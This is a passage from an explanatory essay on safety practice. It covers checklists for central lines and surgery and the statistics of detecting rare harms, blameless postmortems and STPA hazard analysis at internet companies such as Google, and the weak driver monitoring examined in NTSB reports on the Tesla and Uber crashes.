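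The programme may still have had an effect. The waiting units knew it was coming, and some may have begun early, which would make it look less effective than it was. English hospitals had also been working on the problem for years. The Department of Health had promoted nearly the same precautions since 2007, and hospitals faced inspections and compulsory reporting of some infections. The English units therefore started with about half Michigan's mean infection rate and had less room to improve.

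Dixon-Woods and her colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were in the programme. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their work. In five units they said it had strengthened improvements already under way, and in the remaining 11 it had made little difference. Only eight of the 17 units understood that someone was supposed to go through the checklist while the doctor inserted the line, rather than fill it in afterwards, and only two consistently used it that way.

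Even so, most units had adopted the precautions themselves. Staff routinely used chlorhexidine and washed their hands well, even in the two units that had stayed out of the programme, so joining it was evidently not the only way to reach good practice. Some hospitals still fell short. One junior doctor described wearing only gloves to insert lines because the senior doctor did the same and would not allow anything else.

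The English organisers copied Michigan's materials more closely than its methods. Each group of units attended two short training events and never met again, and few people joined the conference calls. Many staff saw the programme as one more demand from a government agency, and thought they had already solved the problem it addressed. In one unit, somebody crossed out the programme's name, "Matching Michigan", on its file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

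In the transformed unit, by contrast, staff found that their infection rate was high. A young senior doctor built a team of doctors and nurses, and had a senior nurse watch him and his colleagues insert lines to show junior doctors that the rules applied to everyone. So the program's tools could work where a respected doctor wanted to use them.

Bion and his colleagues found that hospital units varied widely in how often they sent blood for testing, and a unit that tests less will find fewer infections. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that specialists from several disciplines formed a group in 2011 to create a standardised national surveillance system, but the results from the system's first six years start only in April 2017.

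A similar programme in Spain had more encouraging results. It began in 192 intensive care units in 2009, and the risk of infection halved within 18 months. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*, which covers hospitals in one Spanish region, found that infections from some kinds of catheter became more common on ordinary wards while they fell in intensive care. A general improvement in hygiene would not produce that pattern. The region had other infection programmes, so this one may not explain the whole decline in intensive care.

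### A checklist for surgery

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. They confirm who the patient is and which operation they are doing, check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and count the sponges and instruments. They also introduce themselves by name and discuss what could go wrong. Some items prevent a specific mistake, while others are meant to make it easier for people to speak up later.

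Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

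These are very large effects for a paper checklist. The study had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew that researchers were watching them. The death rates are also based on small numbers, roughly 56 deaths before the checklist was introduced and 32 after. In the four hospitals in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Health systems adopted surgical checklists without waiting for a larger study. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes from more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and three months afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death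 rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that was not statistically significant. The complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

This was also a before-and-after study without comparison hospitals, so other changes in care could have affected its results, as in the 2009 study. But it was far larger, and it measured the results when ordinary hospitals were required to adopt the checklist. Three months may have been too short for surgical teams to form new habits.

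### More favourable results

Hospitals in South Carolina could volunteer for a programme that helped them adapt the checklist and train their teams to use it. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) compared the 14 hospitals that completed the programme with the state's 44 others. The 30-day death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 in the hospitals that finished, and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in the rest. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes the comparison more convincing. But the hospitals chose whether to join and whether to finish, so those that finished may have had more energetic managers and might have improved anyway.

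Scotland introduced the checklist nationally between 2008 and 2010. *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland by use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) examined 6.8 million surgical admissions from 2000 to 2014. The death rate was almost flat before the checklist, fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and fell more slowly afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely explanation. However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and some of the programme's other measures could also have helped surgical patients. As in the South Carolina study, several of the researchers had helped to develop or test the checklist.

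In a randomised trial, the Norwegian researchers Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist in random order to five surgical specialties in two hospitals (*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, 2015). Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but with about 2,200 operations in each group, that difference could have been due to chance.

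| Place | Design | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight countries | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Norway | Randomised order of introduction | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| South Carolina | 14 hospitals that finished the programme, compared with 44 others | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| Scotland | National trend, 2000 to 2014, compared with non-surgical patients | 0.76% | 0.46% |

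The levels differ mainly because the studies covered different kinds of operation, so only the changes are worth comparing. The checklist probably reduces complications when surgical teams use it properly. It may also save lives, but almost certainly fewer than the 2009 study suggested.

### How many operations a trial would need

A fall from 0.71% to 0.65% sounds trivial, but it would mean 60 fewer deaths in every 100,000 operations. Suppose that the checklist really had this effect in Ontario. Statisticians usually want a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of operations needed in each group is then approximately

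n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0071 and p₂ = 0.0065, the formula gives about 294,000 operations in each group. The Ontario study had about 108,000 in each, so it had about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of this size. A trial that randomised whole hospitals would need more operations, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results.

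Halving the difference between two death rates roughly quadruples the number of operations needed to detect it, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. If the checklist had halved deaths in Ontario, about 6,600 operations in each group would have been enough to detect the effect. The Ontario study's margin of error allowed for a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, or a slight increase, but not for anything close to the near-halving that the eight hospitals had reported in 2009.

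Even a long run without accidents proves less than people tend to think. If a harm has probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing none in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% confidence limit of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. A surgeon who has done 300 operations of one kind without a death can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1%. A hospital network would need 39,000 anaesthetics in a row without a death from an anaesthetist's error to show with the same confidence that such errors kill fewer than one patient in 13,000, the rate Lagasse found in the 1990s.

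The rule also applies to Michigan's median of zero. A typical unit there had about 150 catheter-days a month, or 450 a quarter. A unit with no infections in a quarter could still have had a true rate as high as 6.7 per 1,000 catheter-days, more than twice the median before the programme. If every such unit had a true rate of 1.4, the mean at the end of the study, about half of them would have reported no infections in any given quarter by chance. The evidence that infections fell comes from the combined data for all the units, which recorded more than 375,000 catheter-days.

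These numbers partly support Leape and his colleagues. If hospitals adopted only measures that trials had shown to save lives, they would have to reject many measures against rare disasters, even effective ones. But trials could not identify the useless measures either, so anyone who wants to introduce a measure against a rare harm still needs some other reason to believe in it.

Researchers can sometimes measure something more common than death, as the Norwegian researchers did with complications. They can also simulate the rare event. Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, put 17 surgical teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a patient's heart stopping, and randomly chose which ones each team would handle with a checklist. The teams missed 6% of the essential steps with a checklist and 23% without one. The trial cannot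 show how many real patients would survive, but doctors already had good reason to think these steps save lives, and the researchers did not have to wait years for enough real emergencies.

### Whether anyone used the checklist

In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study, Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed because surgical teams had not used it. Ontario hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but Leape did not believe them. A government order does not provide the time, training and local leaders that teams need to change how they work together.

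Observers elsewhere have found that such records can be badly wrong. For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time. No team carried out all 13 items, and the average was 4. Even with researchers' help, the hospitals in the 2009 study raised the share of patients who received all six tracked basic safety measures only from 34% to 57%.

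Low use would explain why Ontario gained so little from the checklist while South Carolina, where hospitals worked through a whole programme, seems to have gained more. It is also a convenient explanation, because no result could change the minds of a safety practice's supporters if they took every success as proof that it works and every failure as proof that nobody used it. Urbach's team had no observers in the operating theatres, so we cannot tell from its data whether Leape was right.

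Even if he was, Ontario's result would still matter to a health minister. The study is a fair test of an order to use the checklist, which is a different intervention from the checklist itself. A minister who wants the benefits seen in South Carolina would also have to pay for training and local leaders, which cost far more than the checklist.

Researchers can separate the two explanations if they measure use and results in the same study. In England, Dixon-Woods and her colleagues learned by observing 17 units that only two consistently used the central-line checklist as intended. A manager can count completed forms from an office, but someone has to be in the room to see whether the surgeon stopped and listened. Hospitals rarely pay for that kind of observation.

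## Software operations at internet companies

Companies that run large websites have no safety regulator, and many of them change their software several times a day. Over the past fifteen years, some have taken up safety science because their own engineers wanted it. They started about two decades after researchers explained how flaws in software design could kill people.

Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died. The machine could treat a patient with a weak electron beam, or with a much stronger beam that struck a metal target and produced X-rays. In some of the accidents an operator corrected a typing mistake so quickly that the software registered only part of the correction, and the strong beam reached the patient with no target in the way. An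 earlier model had the same software fault, but its hardware interlocks shut off the beam. The manufacturer left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

The computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account of the accidents involving the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in 1993. They argued that fixing individual bugs would not make such a machine safe. They also argued that its makers had to assume the software contained errors, build in protection that did not depend on the software, and properly investigate injuries that hospitals reported.

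Regulators in some industries require rigorous methods for software that could kill someone. Khlaaf's *Following the Path of Safety-Critical Systems* describes a "prevalent myth" in other industries that such methods are needlessly complex and suit only the most critical systems.

The myth was partly reasonable, because when a shopping site goes down, engineers can often restore the previous version within minutes, and nobody gets hurt. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, therefore give each service an "error budget", the amount of failure that the company will tolerate. A service that should work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 130 minutes in a 90-day quarter. Developers can release new features as fast as they like until they have used up the budget. Jeffrey Snover, an engineer at Google, explains in the Google SRE Prodcast episode *The One with STPA,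 Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that this balances reliability against innovation. Nobody could set such a budget for radiation overdoses. A company that manages failure this way has little use for Leveson's advice until it faces a loss that it can't accept at all.

### Blameless postmortems at Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, borrowed from resilience engineering, another branch of the safety sciences, which studies how people keep complicated systems working when something unexpected happens. John Allspaw, later Etsy's chief technology officer, used its ideas to change the postmortem, the review a software team writes after an outage. He described the result in a May 2012 post, which he later republished on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*.

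In a "blameless" postmortem, engineers who contributed to an outage explain what they did, saw, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw argued that if managers punish engineers for mistakes, engineers stop giving details. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, faults stay hidden, and the next outage becomes more likely. He still considered engineers accountable, because whoever made the mistake was expected to help prevent the next one.

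Allspaw took much of this from the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel. He also took the idea of a "second story" from a book on human error. The first story of an outage is that somebody made a mistake. The second explains why the action made sense to that person at the time, and it usually involves something in the tools or the organisation.

Like Pierce in anaesthesia, Allspaw was a respected insider, so engineers read him as a peer. He also took a degree in human factors and system safety and wrote his thesis on how teams resolve internet outages, as he recounts in a talk published by IT Revolution.

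### The STELLA report

Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX let safety researchers from Ohio State University spend weeks on their premises, watching engineers deal with faults and hold postmortems. Hospitals rarely fund this kind of observation. In March 2017 about 20 people from these organisations met in New York to compare cases, and a snowstorm called Stella kept some of them there an extra night. SNAFUcatchers' report on the meeting, *Winter storm STELLA*, links the work to research on control room operators that grew after Three Mile Island.

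In one case, a team wanted to set up a single test server. Its web server program was incompatible with a new application, so someone changed the installation instructions to fetch the program's newest version. An automatic process that ran every ten minutes then began installing that version on several hundred other servers, where it would not start. The site stayed up because the updating process was broken on a few machines, which kept running the old version.

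The first story would be about a careless change. The second is that the engineers reasonably but wrongly believed that installing one server could not affect the others. The researchers found similar misunderstandings in all the cases. Nobody can see software running, so engineers work from a mental picture of it, which goes out of date as colleagues change the system. The faults had been present for weeks or months before a minor event triggered them, and the researchers concluded that none of the cases had a single root cause.

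The companies chose cases that their teams had handled fairly well. The report therefore gives a good account of how experts cope, but it cannot show how often such faults occur or whether companies that study them have fewer outages.

### What other companies kept

Allspaw's post led some readers to the research behind it. One of them, writing in Code for America's *From Accident to Investment*, went on to read Dekker's books. Other companies seem to have adopted little more than the meeting and the form.

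An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, describes research, begun in late 2017, on the postmortem templates that companies across the industry fill in after outages. The most common type served mainly to record that the organisation "did something" about the incident, whether or not it worked. Templates rarely had a place for broad findings about the organisation, or a reminder that root causes do not exist. In a survey, 91% of respondents saw collecting and recording fixes as the core purpose of a postmortem.

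The article describes a typical hour-long meeting a few days after an outage. Someone may be assigned to remind everyone that they are blameless. With ten minutes left, someone asks how to prevent another outage like it, and the group lists fixes that it might not carry out. Hospital teams doing root cause analysis worked in much the same way.

For three months the researcher also followed 12 engineers at a company that handled postmortems differently. Its teams usually decided on their own fixes before the meeting, and could decide not to fix something. That left time in the meeting to discuss what each team had believed about the system and where those beliefs conflicted. After one outage, the company discovered that its security engineers did not know which versions of their software library other teams were using. The security engineers began to track the versions and ask teams with old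 ones why they had not upgraded.

The study covered only one company, selected because it already performed well, and did not measure outages. It does suggest that companies lose the second story when they turn the postmortem into a form, because even with a rule against blame, which is easy to copy, someone has to know how to draw that story out.

### Leveson's methods reach reliability engineers

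After the Therac-25 work, Leveson developed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a loss of control over a system rather than a chain of broken parts. Engineers use two methods based on it, STPA to look for hazards in advance and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to investigate accidents.

Leveson presented these ideas to reliability engineers at their European conference in 2019 and included the Therac-25 among her cases. Nolan (2020) retells another of the cases in *Constraints and Controls*. A fighter pilot on a training exercise chose a dummy missile and fired at a colleague's aircraft. Nothing had broken, but an antenna was in front of the dummy, so the firing aircraft's software substituted a different missile, which was live.

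Nolan, a reliability engineer at the messaging company Slack, writes that the talk "really resonated" because her colleagues see such interactions every day. In 2016, for example, Reddit engineers switched off a program that adjusts the number of servers, so that they could do maintenance safely. Another program switched it back on, and the site went down.

Nolan also translated STAMP into her profession's vocabulary. A limit on how the system may behave resembles a "service level objective", the target a team sets for a service, and feedback resembles the measurements that show whether the service meets that target. This makes the theory more approachable, but a reader could conclude that reliability engineers already do everything it recommends.

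The software engineer Lorin Hochstein attended Leveson's annual workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2020 and described it in Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020). Hochstein liked the method and thought internet companies could use it, as the network company Akamai already had. But he doubted any group of engineers knew enough about a constantly changing system to draw all its control loops. He also found the model of human behaviour too simple, because people invent workarounds that designers don't know about. When he asked Leveson and her colleague John Thomas for a case in which a system designed with STPA had an accident, they knew of none. This worried him because every method has weaknesses, and they had apparently not yet encountered the weaknesses of STPA.

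These doubts stem from a disagreement within the safety sciences. Resilience engineers expect surprises under any design, so they study how people cope with them. Leveson thinks that relying on operators to adapt comes close to blaming them when they fail, and she wants designers to control the hazard. An internet company can do both, but it has to decide how to divide its engineers' time between them.

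### STPA on Google's quota system

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). By then, error budgets made no sense for some of the losses it faced. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) mentions privacy breaches, lost data and regulatory breaches, which the company wants to prevent altogether. Ben Treynor Sloss founded site reliability engineering at Google, so this change of mind came from the top of the profession.

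An outage from 2021 illustrates the method. Google gives some internal services a quota of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service's use and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than it has.

The analysis starts with losses, the outcomes that the company will not accept, which in this case means a major outage. The analysts then define hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. One example of a hazard is a critical service having less quota than it needs. A system can stay in a hazardous state for weeks without harm, which gives engineers time to notice the problem and fix it.

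Next the analysts draw the control loop. The rightsizer is the controller, and it controls the quota system. Its control action is to reduce a service's quota, and its only feedback about the service's needs is the service's current usage.

The analysts then ask when the control action would be unsafe, and STPA allows only four kinds of answer. In the table below, the example of a cut below what a service needs comes from Google's outage. The other examples are illustrations.

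| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it needs to | The rightsizer leaves a large unused quota in place while other services run short |
| The controller takes a wrong or inadequate action | The rightsizer cuts a quota below what the service needs |
| The controller acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The rightsizer cuts a quota just before a predictable rise in traffic |
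| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The rightsizer keeps making small cuts after usage has started to rise |

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. For the excessive cut, they look for a fault in the rightsizer's logic, in the feedback it receives, in the path that carries its commands, and in the quota system that carries them out. Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to the logic. They understood the feedback less well, although several data collectors and some tricky arithmetic went into the usage figure. If that figure came out too low, the rightsizer would work as designed and still cut the service's quota below what it needed.

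This happened in 2021, when the rightsizer received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not alert anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

So feedback failed in two ways. A program received a wrong number, and people received no warning. The delay was a safety feature that could not work without the warning. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a very similar outage with a 30-day delay. There were signs of the coming change, but no engineer was monitoring them.

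Alerting the service's owners would be a fairly weak fix. A stronger one would block any cut below the usage measured by an independent source. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not list their repairs, but they write that these involved redesigning parts of the system that had seemed unrelated.

The example illustrates the method well but is poor evidence for it, because Falzone and Treynor Sloss were writing three years after the outage, when everyone knew which of the many possible faults mattered.

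### A flaw found before launch

Google Maps provided a better test. A team there had designed a program to copy road closures from an outside supplier onto the map, and colleagues had approved the design. Theo Klein, a reliability engineer who says he "used to be an STPA hater", asked the developers for 90 minutes to analyse it.

The supplier periodically sends a new list of closures. The program compares each list with the previous one and adds any new closures to the map. Suppose the second list includes a street closed for a parade, but the program fails to add it to the map. When the third list includes the same street, the program does not treat it as new and never retries the update, so Google Maps directs drivers onto the closed street. The designers had assumed that the previous list always matched the map. Comparing the new list with the map would avoid the problem.

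The request to update the map failed, so Klein and his colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say, as they often do, that no component failed. But failed requests are routine, and the design had no way to recover from one.

The first session revealed about three flaws, and the developers asked for more. Five engineers eventually spent a total of about 27 hours finding and fixing seven flaws. The fixes took little work because nobody had built the program yet, so the team only had to rewrite a document.

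Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that STPA analyses of some of Google's most complex systems found "hundreds of scenarios" that could lead to losses, and that each analysis took weeks of engineer time. Both promote STPA within Google, and they do not say how many of the scenarios would have caused a serious outage or how many an ordinary design review would have caught. Google could find out by giving the same design to two teams and letting only one use STPA.

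Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) claim in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* that, several times, an analysis identified critical flaws weeks before they caused a major outage. If they are right, this is better evidence than a list of outages that never happened, because events confirmed the prediction. It would also mean that Google knew about the flaws and did not fix them in time.

### Teaching the method to Google's engineers

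Holthaus, a technical writer who helps run the training, says it began in 2021 with a class for 40 interested employees. The instructors taught from existing materials, which used cases such as the crash of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Engineers found the cases interesting but said they could not see how these applied to a "pure software system".

The instructors next tried a two-day workshop on drawing control structures, the diagrams of linked control loops on which STPA depends. Seven people came, each with a completely different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. The participants made a solid start but found it hard to choose the right level of detail. The diagrams were also less compelling without the later steps, in which analysts use them to find flaws.

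A three-day workshop on the whole method, built around a real Google system, filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered attended. They enjoyed it, but most never tried the method on their own systems.

Google checked what people did after the course and changed it in response. Registrations alone would have made the programme look like a success. Google now offers 30- and 60-minute tutorials, in the hope that the most motivated people will go on to the workshop. It was also preparing short recorded lessons with homework. After each lesson, engineers would fill in part of an analysis of their own system, and an expert could then help them finish it.

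The training was better received once the instructors began using examples from Google, much as pilots had preferred courses about flying. With local examples, listeners don't have to work out which parts of a spacecraft correspond to which parts of a database. They are also less likely to suspect that the method applies only to other people's problems.

The instructors also learned which two arguments persuaded engineers. The first was that software developers design a system's commands carefully but spend much less time on the feedback it returns. The instructors could often point to a gap at once. In one real analysis, a diagram of only four boxes immediately showed that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. The second argument was that STPA saves effort. An engineer looking for flaws in millions of lines of code does not know where to begin, and STPA can narrow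 the search to a few hundred lines where the dangerous decisions happen.

Google changed the method as well as the examples. Klein says his team usually does "20% of an STPA", because by then it has found so many problems that it rarely has time for the rest. The team chooses what to fix partly by the cost of the repair. Snover contrasts this with the approach at MIT, which he considers right for a nuclear plant, where engineers have to deal with every hazard. The shortened version keeps the control diagram and the questions, which seem to provide most of the benefit. But Google can no longer claim that the analysis is complete, although its trainers still advertise a "comprehensive list" of all the ways a system can have a loss.

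### Talks in 2025 and 2026

Google's engineers have since taken the method to other companies. Klein presented the road closures at a reliability conference in March 2025 and promised in the abstract, *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, to help listeners become "a 1000x engineer". The leaders of the October 2025 workshop promised less, and warned participants that 90 minutes would not be enough to learn the method. One of them, Ruben Barroso, had by then spent five years applying STPA and CAST to dozens of Google's internal systems, according to the abstract by Klein and colleagues. The same three people led another session in Seattle in March 2026, *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026).

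Barroso (2025), in *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, compared CAST with Google's usual root cause analysis. Google Maps had imported city names from the US Census, and the names were wrong in six states. The root cause analysis attributed the errors to inadequate checking tools and a poor choice of states to sample. Using CAST, Barroso also examined why capable people had thought the data was fine. The managers had assumed that every state produced its data the same way, and did not know that the tool's default checks were unsuited to this kind of data. During the repair, manual corrections conflicted with the automatic one because nobody was clearly in charge. Barroso considered the lessons from CAST far better. They do go deeper, but he would probably have found something new on a second look at the incident with either method.

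Other speakers applied STPA to different kinds of work. *STPA for program management* (MIT STAMP Workshop, 2025), subtitled "Burden or boon?", describes a team, apparently at Google, that selected training materials on generative AI and used STPA on its own programme. Three people met for about an hour a week over four months, and the work took roughly 50 hours in all.

The Google engineer Yury Niño combined STPA with chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. In *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (MIT STAMP Workshop, 2026), Niño used STPA to decide which failures to cause, such as a five-second delay in a chat assistant's calls to a bank's computers. Reliability engineers already know how to run such experiments, so this may be an easier way to introduce them to STPA than a three-day course. Niño also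 listed Google Maps, Google Cloud and the driverless car company Waymo as users of STPA.

The publisher scheduled the second edition of the profession's standard handbook, *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), for October 2026. It is due to include a chapter on safety engineering that opens with a real outage of Google Maps in Japan. Oracle has a group for cloud and AI safety engineering, according to the speaker biography of its head, Rinehart (2026). Google still describes STAMP on its website as a model it is "exploring", although Falzone and Treynor Sloss wrote in 2024 that the company had adopted it.

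As STPA spreads, organisations can adopt it in name only, as many did with blameless postmortems. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) audits a US government project that had spent years applying STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results. The audit used an industry standard published in March 2025, after at least some of the work was done. The project fully met none of the standard's 70 items and did not address 57 of them at all. The engineers were talented and used STPA's terminology, but they had no formal training, no experienced person to guide them and no plan for checking the quality of their work.

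Thomas helped to develop STPA, and he and Young present the audit as a reply to anyone who would conclude that "STPA doesn't work". Leape defended the surgical checklist in a similar way, but Thomas and Young had examined how people used the method. Still, Google's "20%" analyses found real flaws, even though they would probably also score badly against the full standard. Having someone there who knew the method well may have mattered more than how many steps the team completed.

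## Driver monitoring in partly automated cars

People had several weeks to stop a dangerous change by Google's quota rightsizer, but nobody was watching. A partly automated car also relies on a person to step in, and may leave only a few seconds to do it. In Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and take over whenever the system misses something. Psychologists knew decades before such cars went on sale that people are bad at this kind of watching.

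### Why people watch reliable machines badly

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked British radar operators to spend two hours watching the hand of a clock for irregular movements. According to Davies (2016), their accuracy fell sharply after 30 minutes, and later experimenters saw a similar decline after 15. This decline is called *vigilance decrement*.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. She wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching something on which very little happens, and Colyer (2020), in *Ironies of automation*, applies this passage to self-driving cars. The operator also gets less practice at running the process by hand, yet has to take over when something goes wrong and skill matters most.

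The paper became famous, but designers kept giving people this job. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that 1,800 scholarly works had cited the paper by November 2016, and judged that the issues it raised were still unresolved. Strauch had retired from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents.

Mackworth's half-hour may not apply to driving, because a road is more interesting than a clock. But NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reviews studies in which ordinary drivers also paid less attention when the car was steering. They used phones and screens more and looked away from the road for longer. Some of this inattention is mind-wandering. Some is deliberate, because drivers learn from experience that the system can handle, say, a straight road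 in light traffic, and they stop checking it there.

### The Williston crash and the 2017 recommendations

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, hit a truck turning across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Tesla's Autopilot was steering. It had steered for 37 minutes of the trip, and in that time it had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

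The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also blamed Autopilot's design for allowing that overreliance. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use the system only on roads with entrance and exit ramps. The car could detect what kind of road it was on, but the software still let drivers switch the system on elsewhere.

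Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. The board called this a "poor surrogate", because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. A better method was already on the market in Cadillac's Super Cruise system, which used an infrared camera to track the driver's head.

In September 2017 the board recommended that Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo prevent drivers from using their systems in conditions the systems were not designed for, and find a more effective way to detect inattention and alert the driver.

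### How the companies answered

Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the board accepted their answers, according to Claims Journal (2020). Most organisations reply within 90 days, but Duffy (2020) counted 882 days without a formal reply from Tesla. In October 2021 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company still had not responded (Krisher, 2021). By 2026 the board had rated five of the six companies' responses on driver monitoring acceptable and one unacceptable. It does not name the company with the unacceptable response, but presumably it is Tesla.

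In 2016, after the Williston crash, Tesla shortened the time before Autopilot warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel, and made the timing depend on the type of road. It later told Consumer Reports that software updates had improved its safeguards. But it continued to rely on the steering wheel to monitor drivers.

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash (CollisionWeek, 2020). The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, complained of a "lack of system safeguards to prevent foreseeable misuses of technology" (Nation Thailand, *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, 2020).

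The board could do little more than complain, because it has no regulatory power over carmakers. Congress created it to investigate accidents, determine their causes and recommend improvements. The law bars people who sue for damages from using its accident reports as evidence. This probably makes companies more willing to talk to investigators, but it also means a company can ignore the board with few immediate consequences. A different agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has the power to make a carmaker fix a defect.

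Carmakers also have a commercial reason to keep monitoring weak. People buy these systems partly to relax, and frequent warnings make that harder, while some of the harm from weak monitoring falls on people in other cars. But General Motors, which makes Cadillacs, had the same incentive and fitted a camera anyway. Transport Topics' *Driver Engagement Critical Issue for Cars That Steer Themselves* reports that Tesla lagged behind General Motors.

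### The Uber test car in Tempe

Ordinary drivers may not understand how limited their cars are, but Uber's test operators should have, because their job was to watch the automation. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

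The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph, according to ETSC's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*. At that speed, she was about 100 metres away when they detected her. The operator had been looking at a phone throughout the trip, so fatigue after half an hour of careful watching cannot explain the crash. The board blamed the operator's distraction, but also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little to counter their complacency.

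Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division, no safety manager and no formal safety plan, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Its policy was to spot-check footage of its operators, but it could not give investigators records of any checks for phone use. In October 2017 it had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A second operator might have noticed that the first was watching a video. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators per car (Fortune, 2019).

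Uber then made extensive changes and told the board that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The board recommended that Uber complete its safety management system, and that NHTSA require developers to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. Such assessments remain voluntary. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the board complains that NHTSA does not evaluate them and that many contain little meaningful information.

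### The Autopilot recall

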